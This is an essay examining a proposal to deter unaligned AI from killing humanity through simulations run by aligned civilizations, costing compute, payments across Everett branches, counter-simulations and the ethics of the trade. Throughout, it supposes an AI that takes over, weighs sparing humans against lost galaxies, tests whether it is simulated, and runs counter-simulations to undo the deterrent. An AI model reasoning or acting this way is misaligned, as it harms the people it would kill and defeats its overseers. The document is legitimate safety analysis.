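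A deterrence simulation needs less than that. Simulating eight billion people for ten years would take about 2.5 × 10³⁵ operations at the top of Bostrom's range. One planet-sized computer could therefore run four million simulations per second, or a trillion in about three days. If the civilization then paid ten planets per simulation, it would need ten trillion planets.

Simulating brains convincingly may take more computation than Bostrom's range allows, especially if the AI scans them. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimates that a brain model that follows the electrical behavior of each part of each neuron would need about 10²² operations per second. At that level of detail, the trillion simulations would take the same computer about 800 years, which is still a very small use of resources compared with ten trillion planets.

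The astrophysicist Franco Vazza reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025). He used the physical link between information and energy to calculate the energy and power needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, or the Earth at just enough resolution to match observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found that even the least demanding of these needs an astronomical amount of energy or power. He thinks only a universe with very different physics could simulate ours.

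The two estimates differ because they assume different levels of detail. Vazza's includes the physics down to very small scales, whether or not anyone is looking. Bostrom counted only the computation needed to simulate minds. He assumed that the simulators would leave out the inside of the Earth, compress the distant stars, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody was about to observe it. For example, they could give a neutrino detector believable readings without simulating any neutrinos. Bostrom agreed that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level was infeasible without radically new physics.

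Deterrence simulations are somewhere in between, because an AI is much harder to fool than a person. It might build better detectors, compare their readings, and notice inconsistencies that no human would. The simulators would then have to compute more physics or fake it better. Vazza's result gives an AI some reason to doubt that its world is a simulation, but only if the AI assumes that the simulators live under the same physics and can't take shortcuts. Matolcsi points out that the AI can't know what forms of computation exist outside its world.

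### Running the AI

Simulators must also compute the AI's thinking. They can't approximate it as they would a mountain, because the AI's choice depends on how the thinking goes. If a young AI runs on 100 million processors that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, it needs 10²³ operations per second in total. That is about an eighth of what the simulated people need at the bottom of Bostrom's range and a tiny fraction of what they need at the top, so simulating the AI adds relatively little computation.

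The simulation would need much more computing power if the AI expanded inside it. If the AI turned a planet into a computer as fast as the simulators' own, they would need a planet-sized computer to keep up with it. Simulating a trillion such AIs would take a trillion of these computers. Matolcsi's terms avoid this by requiring the AI to bind itself before it builds much smarter successors. The terms also treat the AI as testing the simulation if it runs computations or experiments that it expects would take the simulators a great deal of computing power, though he doubts that it could do anything that demanding without leaving its planet. Once the AI has bound itself, the simulators can end the test and give it what they promised.

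The Base Cost also includes the afterlife, which lasts much longer than the test. If a trillion simulations each leave behind eight billion people, running all of those people takes about 8 × 10³⁸ operations per second at the top of Bostrom's range. That is less than a thousandth of the capacity of one planet-sized computer, though simulating a pleasant environment for them would presumably add to this.

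Running the tests on real planets with faked skies would take far more resources. Each test would use up at least one planet, a tenth of the AI's reward, and life on Earth took about four billion years to produce anyone who could build a computer. If only one suitable planet in a thousand ever produced AI builders, each test would need a thousand planets, a hundred times what the simulators meant to give the AI.

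### Why the number of simulations may not matter

For an AI that maximizes expected resources, only the total payment matters, which is the number of simulations, *n*, times the reward in each, *R*. Soares used an extreme case to show that more simulations alone make little difference. Suppose that humanity survives in one world in a billion, and that the survivors simulate the AI a trillion times. Counting copies, the AI should think it is a thousand times more likely to be simulated than real. But the survivors still control only a billionth as much as the AIs they hope to influence, so they couldn't buy those AIs' universes even by handing over all of their own.

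Soares first offered this as an objection to the whole scheme. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed out that Matolcsi asks for only one planet, and Soares accepted the correction. He still thought that running a trillion copies didn't help. To get one planet from each of a billion AIs, the survivors have to pay slightly less than a billion planets to break even, however they divide the payment. If they divided a billion planets among a trillion simulations, each copy would get a thousandth of a planet. The AI would be 99.9% sure that it was in a simulation and would have almost nothing to gain from cooperating.

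This is true whether the AI follows causal or updateless decision theory, as long as it maximizes expected resources. For a causal AI, some simulations must exist, but it multiplies probabilities by rewards just as an updateless AI does. Greenblatt agreed with Soares about sensible AIs with roughly linear goals.

Matolcsi accepts this in theory but still prefers many simulations, in case the AI is less consistent, as people often are. Someone who would ignore a one in a million chance of ten million planets might take a two in three chance of ten planets very seriously. Splitting the ten million planets among a million simulations would also take almost no extra computing power. On the estimate above, a planet-sized computer could run them all in about a quarter of a second. Computing power is therefore no reason to run only a few simulations, but concern for the people inside them is.

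Greenblatt found it odd to rely on AIs that respond to how many copies of them are simulated. If we can sway an AI by running many simulations of it, so can everyone else, and they will bid against one another until they are offering about as much as its concessions are worth. Matolcsi granted that others might make better offers, but he thought an AI might consider its makers' descendants first and spare the humans before considering anyone else.

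### The price of a year's delay

The proposal assumes that an AI would give up only one planet by sparing humans. It may have to give up far more. The fastest way to colonize space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for building probes, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that left the Earth alone might have to start more slowly, and more of the universe would become unreachable during the delay.

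Matolcsi takes his figures from the philosopher Toby Ord. Because space is expanding, about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach each year. That is one part in 5 billion of the *reachable universe*, the matter that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to. If each galaxy has about 100 billion stars, the AI loses more than 9,000 stars per second. Even if a planet were worth as much to it as a star, a reward of ten planets would offset only about a thousandth of a second of these losses.

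Rival civilizations could increase the loss from delay by taking territory that the AI could otherwise have had. Matolcsi puts the nearest ones at least 100 million light years away because, if they were more common, someone would have conquered the Earth already. He concludes that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million of the AI's territory. That is slightly too low for a civilization with rivals on every side. If both sides expand at nearly the speed of light and meet halfway, the loss is up to three parts in 100 million, because a small percentage cut in a sphere's radius cuts its volume by about three times that percentage. The calculations below use his figure because a factor of three matters little here.

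The true delay might be less than a year. Matolcsi argues that a careful AI should learn to build successors it can trust, and think through questions about simulations and trade, before launching probes it might lose control of. If that takes years anyway, it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. Some AIs also won't care much about losing a few galaxies at the edge of the reachable universe. If the simulators find an AI that does care, Matolcsi would have them check how much it expects to lose and commit to giving it significantly more.

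Others thought that an AI would lose more from a year's delay. Greenblatt noted that it might prefer to have things sooner, and that it would lose an enormous amount by waiting if several AIs were competing. Another commenter worried that leaving humans alive would give them time to build a hostile AI. If sparing people adds a one in 10,000 chance of losing everything, the AI loses a ten-thousandth of the universe in expectation, which is 10,000 times as much as it loses from a year's delay with rivals. Matolcsi answered that the AI may first stop people from building rivals, and that it doesn't need to hunt down every person to do so.

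A third commenter suggested that the AI could avoid the delay by moving everyone to a space station weighing about a trillion tons, dismantling the Earth, and giving people a new planet a few thousand years later. This would earn the AI less than the full reward, because Matolcsi asks it to leave people free on Earth, but it would probably be much better for the people than dying.

### What the civilization would have to pay

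Suppose that an AI gives up a share *x* of its universe by sparing people, and that a share *a* of civilizations align their AI. If all their universes are the same size, each aligned civilization must pay a share *y* of its own, where

*y* > *x*·(1 − *a*)/*a*.

This is the same inequality as before, with the total payment in place of *n* and *R*, and with both promises certain. The table gives the payments at which the AI would be indifferent, counting one planet per star. Soares chose the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵, about one in 4 × 10²², because there are roughly 2⁷⁵ stars to buy.

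| Share of civilizations that succeed | If sparing people costs one planet | If it costs a year, with no rivals | If it costs a year, with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 100 million |
| 1% | 99 planets | 1 part in 50 million | 1 part in a million |
| One in a billion | 1 billion planets | 20% of the universe | 10 universes |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | every planet | 8 trillion universes | 380 trillion universes |

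In the top row, the scheme uses so little of the universe that a few enthusiasts could fund it. Matolcsi imagines that the people alive today divide the universe equally. One part in 100 million would then equal the shares of 80 people. If only 1% of civilizations succeeded, each successful one would need the shares of about 8,000 people, which doesn't seem impossible either.

No payment is large enough if fewer than about one civilization in 100 million succeeds when there are rivals, or one in 5 billion when there are none. The scheme would probably fail even at much higher success rates, because nobody will spend a whole universe on it. Matolcsi thinks it would be quite easy to raise one ten-millionth of a universe. With rivals, that would pay for a year's delay only if at least 9% of civilizations succeed, while without rivals 0.2% would be enough.

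Greenblatt counted aliens as well as humans. He supposed that evolved life ends up with 1% of all resources and spends a millionth of its share on saving others from being killed, or one part in 100 million overall, which he thought would buy a lot. That is fifty times what would be lost to a year's delay without rivals, but only just enough to cover the loss with rivals. He thought the payment should probably be between a billionth and a ten-millionth of the universe, rather than a few planets.

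Changing how the AI takes over would require offering it far more. If killing everyone raised its chance of victory by one percentage point, the AI would give up 1% of the universe in expectation by sparing them. To make up for that, the civilization would have to give the AI 1% of its own universe if half of all civilizations succeeded at alignment, and 99% if one in a hundred did. Greenblatt also thought that altering an AI's takeover plans would take much more than a ten-millionth of the universe.

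Minds stored as software are at the other extreme. Greenblatt guessed that once an AI had scanned everyone, running the copies in a reasonable way would take much less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe. If so, aligned civilizations could make the payments even if only 2⁻⁷⁵ of them existed, because each would need to give up less than 0.4% of its universe. This guess leaves out the resources needed to scan people. Most people also don't want an AI to kill them and keep a copy.

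### Seventy-five coin tosses from victory

The bottom row of the table depends on an argument about quantum mechanics. According to the many-worlds interpretation, whenever a quantum event could turn out in several ways, it turns out in all of them, each in a separate branch of reality called an Everett branch, after the physicist Hugh Everett. Humanity might lose control of AI in this branch and keep it in another, and the survivors there could try to rescue the people here.

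Soares warned that a 20% chance of success may just reflect our ignorance of a fact that is the same in every branch, so it doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of them. Suppose you think there is an even chance that alignment is easy enough for a clumsy civilization, and an even chance that it is far beyond us. Then humanity may survive in nearly every branch or in almost none. If survival would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, humanity survives in only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches. Even if the survivors spent everything they had, they could hardly buy a single star for the other branches.

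Matolcsi first took this to be a claim about the final minute before someone switches on the AI. Soares said he had deliberately left the starting point open, because moving it involves a trade-off. If the branches split very recently, the survivors are almost exactly the same people as those who died in the other branches and would care a great deal about them, but there are hardly any such survivors. An earlier split leaves more survivors, but they have far more lost populations to rescue and less reason to choose this one.

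Matolcsi replied that the world is too chaotic for the outcome to be so fixed, even over five years. A nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip production, or the president of El Salvador could hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalize the experiments. Matolcsi also saw no reason to start from the present. An AI needs only to believe that some civilization roughly like ours succeeded and had the same idea, and that civilization's history could have diverged from ours 200 years ago.

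Matolcsi and Greenblatt then argued against Soares using his own career. Soares works on AI safety, so he presumably thinks his work might make a difference. Greenblatt supposed that Soares is 35 and that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if he had never existed. Tiny accidents determined which child his parents had, so roughly one quantum coin toss 35 years ago could have changed the chance of survival by one in 10 billion. That is about four trillion times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Changes within the past ten years would also be enough to exceed 2⁻⁷⁵. About ten coin tosses might have spared him an illness and given him another week of work, which Greenblatt valued at one part in 10 trillion. Matolcsi concluded that if quantum luck mattered as little as Soares said, Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

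Soares answered that people should try to save the world even if physics has already fixed the outcome, because they don't know what the outcome is. His work matters in worlds where humanity has a chance, but he was talking about worlds where it doesn't. I think this answer succeeds, because Greenblatt's calculation averages over both kinds of world, as he partly acknowledged when he called the argument messy. The calculation shows that 2⁻⁷⁵ is too low as an overall estimate, but not that it is too low for a world that is already doomed.

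Soares also made only a modest claim about the number, which was the point at which survivors can no longer buy a star for each of the losers. His best guess was that a doomed Earth would now need more than 75 lucky events to survive, though he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument. He thought 75 would very likely be enough if the lucky events started 50 years ago, because different people could replace much of the population in that time.

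Greenblatt's figure isn't very comforting in any case. If only one branch in 10 billion survived, the survivors could easily compensate an AI for a planet, but even their whole universe wouldn't be enough to compensate it for a year's delay. Greenblatt called odds like that "rough from a trade perspective."

### What if the AI doesn't know the odds?

The dispute matters less if the AI has to decide before it knows how hard alignment is. Suppose it thinks that either 90% of civilizations like its makers' succeed at alignment or practically none do, and that the two are equally likely. The average is 45%, so the AI should accept any payment more than about 1.2 times what it gives up, even though it may well be in a world where practically none succeed. Once it works out that alignment is nearly impossible, no payment is large enough to be worth accepting the deal.

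One commenter argued that the AI can't know in advance that humans would always fail. It would first need evidence about how intelligent they are, and passing the test presumably means committing itself before it collects that evidence. Another replied that superintelligences can take as long as they like to work things out before they trade. The first commenter is right about AIs that accept Matolcsi's terms, but an AI that has just defeated its makers' best attempt at alignment may already know a good deal about how hard alignment is.

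The bargain is also odd because, if alignment is nearly impossible everywhere, almost no one will ever reward the AI for sparing people. It would be sparing them for a reward it might have received if the facts had been different. An updateless AI may be willing to do that, but the humans' survival would depend on its having committed to the bargain before it learned what the facts were.

The civilization can at least adjust its spending after it succeeds. Matolcsi suggests that it could ask its superintelligence how likely success had been, then run more simulations and pay more if success had been unlikely. One commenter suggested that civilizations that were likely to succeed wouldn't need to run any simulations, because an AI that saw capable people fail would already suspect that it was in a simulation. But if no such civilization ran simulations, that suspicion would be mistaken, and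 a clever AI might realize this.

Matolcsi's idea of simulating Earths inside much smaller universes could also reduce the resources needed, if it made a real AI expect richer simulators. In the comments, he compared this to people in large universes rescuing people in small ones, in the hope that people in a still larger universe would rescue them too. He saw that people in the largest universe would have no one to hope for, and he didn't know what to do if there was no largest one. Greenblatt doubted that this would work, because rescuing people in places that make up more of reality should take more resources.

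### Which AIs should they pay?

The survivors also have to work out whom to pay. Soares pointed out that unaligned AIs won't all want paperclips, and some might want giant gold obelisks. The survivors can't see which kind of AI killed people elsewhere. Another commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to specify an unaligned AI that could arise on Earth. There would then be 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs, about 10³⁰, and the universe wouldn't have enough planets to give ten to each.

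Matolcsi's solution is for each civilization to choose at random which kind of AI to pay. If there are 100 equally common kinds, each takes over one lost world in a hundred and is paid by one aligned civilization in a hundred. Both sides of the inequality are a hundred times smaller, so the AI's decision stays the same. This also works with 2¹⁰⁰ kinds, if there are enough civilizations to choose among them. Greenblatt thought that an updateless AI with reasonable beliefs would accept the deal even if those other civilizations were only possible, not actual.

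Soares objected that the survivors couldn't tell which worlds were real. He compared the problem to gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to invent an arrangement of particles that looks right today, but extremely hard to invent one that would return to the corner if you ran time backwards. Similarly, the survivors could easily invent worlds that look real, but physics would have produced hardly any of them. He guessed that even after using the resources of whole stars on the problem, they might still be 50 bits short of identifying the real ones. They would then waste all but one part in 2⁵⁰ of their payments. If, in addition, only one branch in a billion survived, they couldn't buy a star. He thought they might easily be 1,000 bits short, which would leave them with practically nothing to offer.

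Matolcsi answered that the AI is equally ignorant. It can't work out from how the universe began which worlds physics produces, so it can't tell whether its own world is one of the real ones. After a long and irritable exchange, he offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would say. Soares accepted, but Matolcsi persuaded him while they were settling the terms in private, so the bet never went ahead.

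Soares conceded that the simulators' uncertainty needn't put them at a disadvantage, because their simulations are themselves real events in a real branch. They could also watch a real young species instead of guessing, and even if they guessed badly, AIs that couldn't tell the difference would end up with more by accepting. But he didn't concede that survivors are common. The 1,000 missing bits no longer add to the price, but the (1 − *a*)/*a* in the formula still does.

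### Counter-simulations and rival bids

A victorious AI could try to undo the deterrent with simulations of its own. Lucius Bushnaq worked out how many it would need. Let *p* be the chance that humans win, and suppose that they then run *s* simulations. Across all worlds, there are on average *p·s* simulations run by humans. If the AI wins, which happens nearly every time when *p* is small, it runs *m* simulations of its own early life. It wants its younger self to assign a probability of no more than *p′* to being in one of the human simulations, so it needs

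*p·s*/(*p·s* + *m*) ≤ *p′*.

When *p′* is also small, *m* must be at least about *s·p*/*p′*. If humans have a one in a million chance of winning and would run a billion simulations, the AI can keep its younger self 99% confident that it isn't in one of theirs by running only about 100,000 of its own, because humans so rarely win.

Bushnaq also estimated what the humans would have to spend. If preserving humanity costs the AI *c*, it will pay for counter-simulations whenever they cost less than that. The humans spend only in the fraction *p* of cases where they win, so they need to spend about *c*/*p* to make their spending worth more than *c* on average. For small *p*, this matches the price in the table. Bushnaq doubted that anyone would compete through simulations this way. He expected both sides to reach the settlement they would get from ordinary bargaining, in which people who would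 win with probability *p* keep roughly that share of the universe. They would get one more year of human life rather than a billion if that was all their share could pay for.

Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to match the humans' numbers and also outbid their payments. He expects the humans to bid more, because some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values resources linearly wouldn't spend more than a planet to gain one.

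That answer works for an AI that cares about total payments. An AI influenced by the number of simulations might be easier to sway if someone ran counter-simulations, which could be short, crude and free of any reward. But once the AI has won, its earlier self has already chosen, so under causal decision theory it has no reason to use resources to influence that choice unless it bound itself beforehand. An updateless AI might run the counter-simulations, but if it maximizes expected resources, the number of simulations never affected its choice.

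Soares raised a different kind of competition, from unaligned AIs in other branches that might make offers of their own. One that liked staples, for example, could promise to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer turned its last planet into staples. If there are enough offers like this, the humans have to beat the best of them as well as make up for what the AI gives up. Matolcsi again answered that human wishes are unusual. He thought AIs elsewhere would find it hard to outbid people for the Earth, because few of them would want to protect anything on it. AIs with linear goals could still trade with each other in ways that leave the Earth alone, for instance by making objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews.

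## Is rescuing people in another world worth the price?

In the example of a hundred civilizations, the fifty that align their AI together run a hundred deterrence simulations and give up ten planets for each. If every unaligned AI would otherwise kill its humans but accepts the offer, people survive in a hundred worlds instead of fifty. But the successful civilizations give up 1,000 planets so that people elsewhere can keep fifty, which leaves people with 950 fewer planets overall. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the successful civilizations would have done with those planets.

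### The same people alive, or more people

*Total utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. A total utilitarian who can fill every planet with equally happy people thinks that twice as many planets are twice as good, so she would rather keep ten planets than save one.

Offering the AI fewer planets wouldn't win over a total utilitarian. A paperclip maximizer accepts only if it expects to receive more planets than it gives up, and people lose every planet it receives. So any offer the AI would accept leaves people with fewer planets in total. Matolcsi concedes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian.

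It can be a good deal for someone who cares more about people surviving than about having one more planet. Let *v* be the number of ordinary planets that a surviving Earth is worth to her. With the same symbols as before, and both promises certain, she gains when

*v*·(1 − *a*) > *a·n·R*.

In the example, *v* must exceed 20. If sparing people delays the AI by a year, and it loses about three galaxies as a result, *v* must exceed 300 billion, counting one planet per star. At eight billion people per planet, she would have to care more about saving eight billion people than about creating 2.4 × 10²¹ happy new ones.

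Many people would readily agree with that, even though it sounds extreme. Someone who shares Narveson's view that we are neutral about making happy people sees no value in filling spare planets with them, so *v* has no upper limit for that person.

Even a total utilitarian might give planets to an AI that would otherwise fill its universe with suffering, because she would gain from every galaxy it agreed to leave empty. Matolcsi mentions this as a reason to offer such an AI a much bigger deal. If the AI only wants to make paperclips, the utilitarian should keep her planets.

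### Seats for common sense

Matolcsi describes his values as a *moral parliament*, an idea that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed for people who are unsure which moral view is right. You give each view seats in proportion to how plausible you find it, and imagine its delegates bargaining over what you should do. Matolcsi's utilitarian delegates have no interest in the scheme, but his common-sense delegates want it badly because they don't want his friends and their children to die.

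These delegates are also the reason he asks the AI for so little. He wants it to leave people alone and give the next generation a chance to grow up, have children and improve the Earth. He doesn't ask it to make the best possible use of the planet, because the delegates who would care about that have already voted against the deal.

A parliament helps the scheme because even a small faction can supply the few resources it needs. Suppose common sense holds 1% of the seats and controls 1% of the resources. Giving up one part in 100 million of the universe would use a millionth of its share, and the utilitarians would keep their 99%. Total utilitarians in a real society wouldn't have to contribute either.

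Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, thought that small fractions like this could be misleading. Extra money is worth less and less to us today, partly because there are only so many useful things to spend it on and we run out of the best ones. Someone with savings of $100,000 wouldn't notice losing a hundred-millionth of it, a tenth of a cent. But a future utilitarian would spend her resources directly on what she values for its own sake, and she might never run out of happy lives to create. For her, a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 15 trillion stars, each as useful as the first. So giving up that fraction is trivial only while people keep giving common sense enough weight in their moral decisions, and people who are already safe might give it less.

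### One large universe or two small ones

Soares went further than the total utilitarian. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, he guessed that one big universe is more than twice as "Fun" as two small ones, because two people can have more fun in the same room than alone in separate rooms. If he is right, a planet is worth more as part of a huge civilization than on its own. For example, if a civilization's value is proportional to the number of its planets raised to the power of 1.1, a civilization with 10²¹ planets that gives up ten of them loses about 1,400 times the value of an isolated planet.

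Another commenter found this very implausible, since nobody can know more than a few hundred people well. Two rooms with a trillion people each seemed to him practically the same as one room with two trillion. He would choose a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including his loved ones, over a 1% chance of any outcome, however good, and a 99% chance of extinction.

Another commenter answered that the first was confusing whether you would enjoy other people's company with whether it is good that they exist. In a universe with two inhabited planets and no spaceships, you would presumably want a stranger on the other planet not to be tortured for thousands of years, even though you could never meet or help her. The first commenter replied that things matter to him only if they have some causal connection to his own life.

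His view is awkward for supporters of the scheme. It makes distant planets unimportant, so giving them up is a small sacrifice, but it also makes the people in lost worlds unimportant, because nobody in the aligned civilization will ever meet them or learn what happened to them. To want this trade, you have to care whether distant strangers die but not care much how many ever live. The trade may be easier to want if the worlds split recently, because you could then think of the people in the lost ones as versions of your own friends.

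Matolcsi's reply to Soares was partly about honesty. Soares and Yudkowsky tell people that AI will very probably kill their children. If their real objection to the scheme is that they would rather use the planets for Fun, Matolcsi thinks they should tell those people so, and admit that they don't want to promise perhaps a billionth of humanity's future resources even though doing so could make the deaths much less likely. He respects utilitarians who accept such conclusions openly, but objects when they also appeal to the deaths of children.

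A utilitarian could answer that someone can honestly grieve for one child while sending the only ambulance to ten others. But those ten children already exist, and the people who would fill the spare planets don't. Parents who hear the warning are thinking of their own children, and they would want to know that the person warning them gives those children no more weight than possible people in another galaxy. So Matolcsi is right about anyone whose main objection is the price.

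Soares probably isn't such a person. He was answering a question about trades between branches, and his example was half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of Fun. He accepted that survivors might give up some stars so that people in many lost worlds could keep an asteroid, if the survivors placed little enough value on extra stars. His more serious doubts were about whether there would be enough survivors to make such trades.

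### Does the trade offer any new hope?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, agreed that arguments of this kind work but doubted that they should change what anyone does now. He described such trades as a possible multiplier on success, because civilizations have more to trade when more of them align their AI, and nothing to trade if none do. Anyone who wants more for people across all these worlds still has to make alignment succeed somewhere, since trade only changes who owns which planets and leaves people with fewer of them. Habryka noted that the exchange rate could improve if each side built things that served both sides' goals, but he didn't think this affected the main point.

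He is right about the total and about what people should work on. But Matolcsi was also disputing the prediction that there is more than an 80% chance of AI killing literally everyone. A trade can make that prediction wrong without giving people any extra planets. In the example, the fifty civilizations that lose control have no success of their own to multiply, but their people survive because of what happened elsewhere. Greenblatt thought that more competent aliens might rescue some people even if every species like ours fails at alignment. Habryka disagreed, though he said he hadn't thought about it very hard.

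Habryka also complained that you could win almost any argument this way. Suppose you predict a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. He could reply that if humanity succeeds, he will spend his share of the universe simulating early Earths where takeoff is slow. If a hundred real worlds have fast takeoffs and he simulates 10,000 slow ones, about 99% of the populations that live through a takeoff will see a slow one. He could then tell you that you will almost certainly see a slow takeoff, although he hasn't learned anything about how fast AI improves.

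Greenblatt answered that the deterrent can save lives in base reality, even on the ordinary view that there is only one real world and nothing outside it matters. If you count only real worlds, Habryka's simulations change nothing, since all hundred real worlds still have fast takeoffs. The deterrence simulations give real AIs a reason to behave differently, so people can survive in more real worlds.

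This can work even with only one real world. If humanity loses there, nobody runs the simulations, and the AI spares people because it can't rule out being in one. If humanity wins, the civilization rewards the AIs it has simulated, and there is no lost world to save. The benefit is clear only to people who don't yet know which will happen. Suppose they think humanity has a 50% chance of losing, and that every AI would kill everyone without the offer but one in ten would accept it. They can then expect the offer to save 400 million lives on average. If a successful civilization runs two simulations and gives ten planets to each AI that accepts, they can expect it to give away one planet on average.

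Habryka accepted that it is more reasonable to care about not dying in base reality than about being right on takeoff speeds. He still thought the argument misled people about what they stood to lose. He argued that a few billion deaths amount to a few decades of population growth, while losing humanity's whole future is vastly worse. An AI that spared people would, he said, still take nearly all of that future. Greenblatt said he also cares mostly about the long term, but he wasn't sure most people would find it extremely bad if an AI eventually left humans in charge of the Earth and the solar system. Matolcsi accepts that if value grows in proportion to resources, keeping the Earth and losing everything else would be a tragedy, so he doesn't want the scheme to make anyone complacent.

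### Bringing out the dying

One commenter proposed a simpler plan. The aligned civilization would simulate many possible worlds, using quantum coin tosses to vary the details, and look for people who were about to die, whether from AI or anything else. It would then move them out of the simulation into its own world. It wouldn't have to fool an AI or bargain with one. Even if a lost world's AI knew for certain that it was real and killed everyone, its victims would live on as copies somewhere else.

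This plan would suit a total utilitarian much better, because the civilization keeps its planets and fills them with happy people. The ten planets that would have gone to one AI could hold ten rescued Earths. Habryka leaned the same way, and wasn't sure he should prefer saving humanity in other universes to simulating it or rebuilding the Earth as a kind of nature reserve in a universe he already controlled.

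Not knowing which worlds are real doesn't spoil the civilization's bargain with the AI, but it would make finding the right people to rescue difficult. If the simulators are 1,000 bits short of identifying a real world, as Soares thought they easily might be, about one in 10³⁰¹ of the worlds they simulate matches a real one. Nearly everyone they brought out would have lived only in the simulation, and would have been in danger only because the simulators put them there.

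Turchin suggested a way around a similar problem, which is to create a random file with a quantum device. The file is extremely unlikely to encode a particular dead person. But in the many-worlds picture, a vast number of your counterparts in other branches do the same thing, so each possible person comes back somewhere, though only in a minute fraction of the branches. If that is good enough, you hardly need a civilization to organize a rescue, since chance alone will produce a copy of everybody in some branch.

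Suppose the simulators could make a perfect copy of a real woman. Parfit imagined a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*. A scanner records his body and builds a replica on Mars, but it damages his heart, so he has a few days to live and can talk to the replica who will carry on his life. Parfit argued that being survived by a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in his place would still be afraid of dying. Soares saw a milder version of this reaction when a friend tossed a quantum coin for a treat and lost. The friend was sad that somebody else would get to eat it, although in the many-worlds picture they were almost exactly the same person.

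Even if Parfit is right, copying the woman doesn't change her last hours. She still sees the attack, and if the simulators copy her just before she dies, so does her replica. Rescuing her where she is would spare her that. It would also let her children grow up on the Earth they know, which Matolcsi's common-sense delegates care about. That is why his terms offer so much less for minds kept as software.

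But Matolcsi also relies on copying people, since that is how he would give simulated people who die the afterlife he promises them. If copying really saves them, it might also save the people of lost worlds, and the civilization could keep its planets. If it doesn't, the simulators are letting simulated people die to protect others.

He could reply that moving a simulated woman's mind to another computer leaves nobody behind, whereas copying a woman in a lost world leaves the original for the AI to kill. Many people would accept that distinction, but billions of lives would depend on its being right. It also applies only if the simulators move each mind before it dies. If an AI destroys a simulated brain and the simulators later restore a saved version, the woman who died is in much the same position as Parfit on Earth.

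Matolcsi doesn't claim that his values are fully coherent. Arguments about coherence have made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, but he suspects that every moral theory ends up somewhat incoherent, and he still wants life on Earth to continue in the normal way. An AI in a lost world would have to guess whether the people who succeeded elsewhere also want this. If it expects them to be satisfied with copies, it has no reason to expect a reward for sparing the originals.

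## Would a civilization that is already safe keep the promise?

People who decide today that the trade is worth making will have to decide again if they build an aligned superintelligence. By then, no AI will be threatening them. Running deterrence simulations would protect nobody in their own world, and nobody there could force them to do it. An AI in a lost world has to guess what people in that position would do, but everything it can read about their intentions was written before they were safe.

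Matolcsi described this problem in his own case in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He is afraid now of an AI killing everyone he knows, so a tiny fraction of the universe seems worth giving up to prevent it. A million years after a happy ending, he expects the fear to be gone. His more enlightened, more utilitarian self might then think that giving up ten planets for a strange trade is far too much. So he wanted to commit himself in advance to saving the others anyway, which he described as his current self "yelling at my future self" to do it.

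### A good plan that nobody wants to carry out

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*: a plan is best when its maker adopts it, but its maker has no reason to carry it out when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), part of the work that won them a Nobel prize. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain, so its policy is never to build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can see that once there are houses on the plain, the government will prefer to protect them, even though its goals haven't changed. So they build houses there, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

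The plan to run deterrence simulations can fail in the same way. Suppose there is only one real world, with an even chance of aligning its AI, and its people think saving the Earth is worth a hundred ordinary planets. They plan to run two simulations if they succeed, and to give the AI ten planets for each. Before they know the outcome, they expect to give up ten planets on average. If the plan persuades the AI, it also saves the Earth in the half of cases where they fail, which is worth fifty planets on average. Once they have succeeded, carrying out the plan means giving up twenty planets without saving anyone.

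A government suffers when people don't trust its word. For example, if it says it won't protect houses on a flood plain and people don't believe it, they build there anyway. It also deals with the same public year after year, so it can earn a reputation for keeping its promises. An aligned civilization loses nothing by being unreliable, because if an AI in a world where alignment failed correctly predicts that people in the safe world won't keep their promise, only the people in the AI's own world suffer.

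Derek Parfit's hitchhiker story, from *Reasons and Persons*, involves only two people, and reputation plays no part in it. In the version decision theorists usually tell, you are stranded in a desert without money when a driver stops. He offers to take you to town if you pay him when you arrive, and he is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. If you are purely selfish, you know you will have no reason to pay once you are in town. The driver can tell that you won't pay, so he leaves without you.

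A hitchhiker who reaches town owes his life to the driver, who would have left him behind if he were the sort of person who doesn't pay. The aligned civilization is safe because it built a good superintelligence, not because of anything an unaligned AI did, and it would be just as safe if everyone in it had always meant to break the promise. It is more like the man whom God asks for $5 because a coin has come up heads, in the earlier example that decision theorists call *counterfactual mugging*. Someone could gladly pay the driver for saving his life and still refuse God, who has done nothing for him.

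The AI also can't see anyone's face. In one variation on the hitchhiker story, the driver listens from far away through a microphone while the hitchhiker mutters to himself about what he would do if someone rescued him. An AI that reads Matolcsi's essay is in much the same position, because it overhears frightened people talking about what they will do when they are safe.

### Comic books and action figures

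Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised against committing to the scheme. He thought people should commit only to considering it carefully once they were safe, and to carrying it out if it still seemed good. Matolcsi worried that the scheme would then fail, because if he thought carefully with nothing at stake, he might decide that he was a total utilitarian after all. He asked whether he could reasonably make an intermediate promise to carry out the scheme if its upsides and downsides turned out to be about what they had seemed in 2024, with no serious new downsides.

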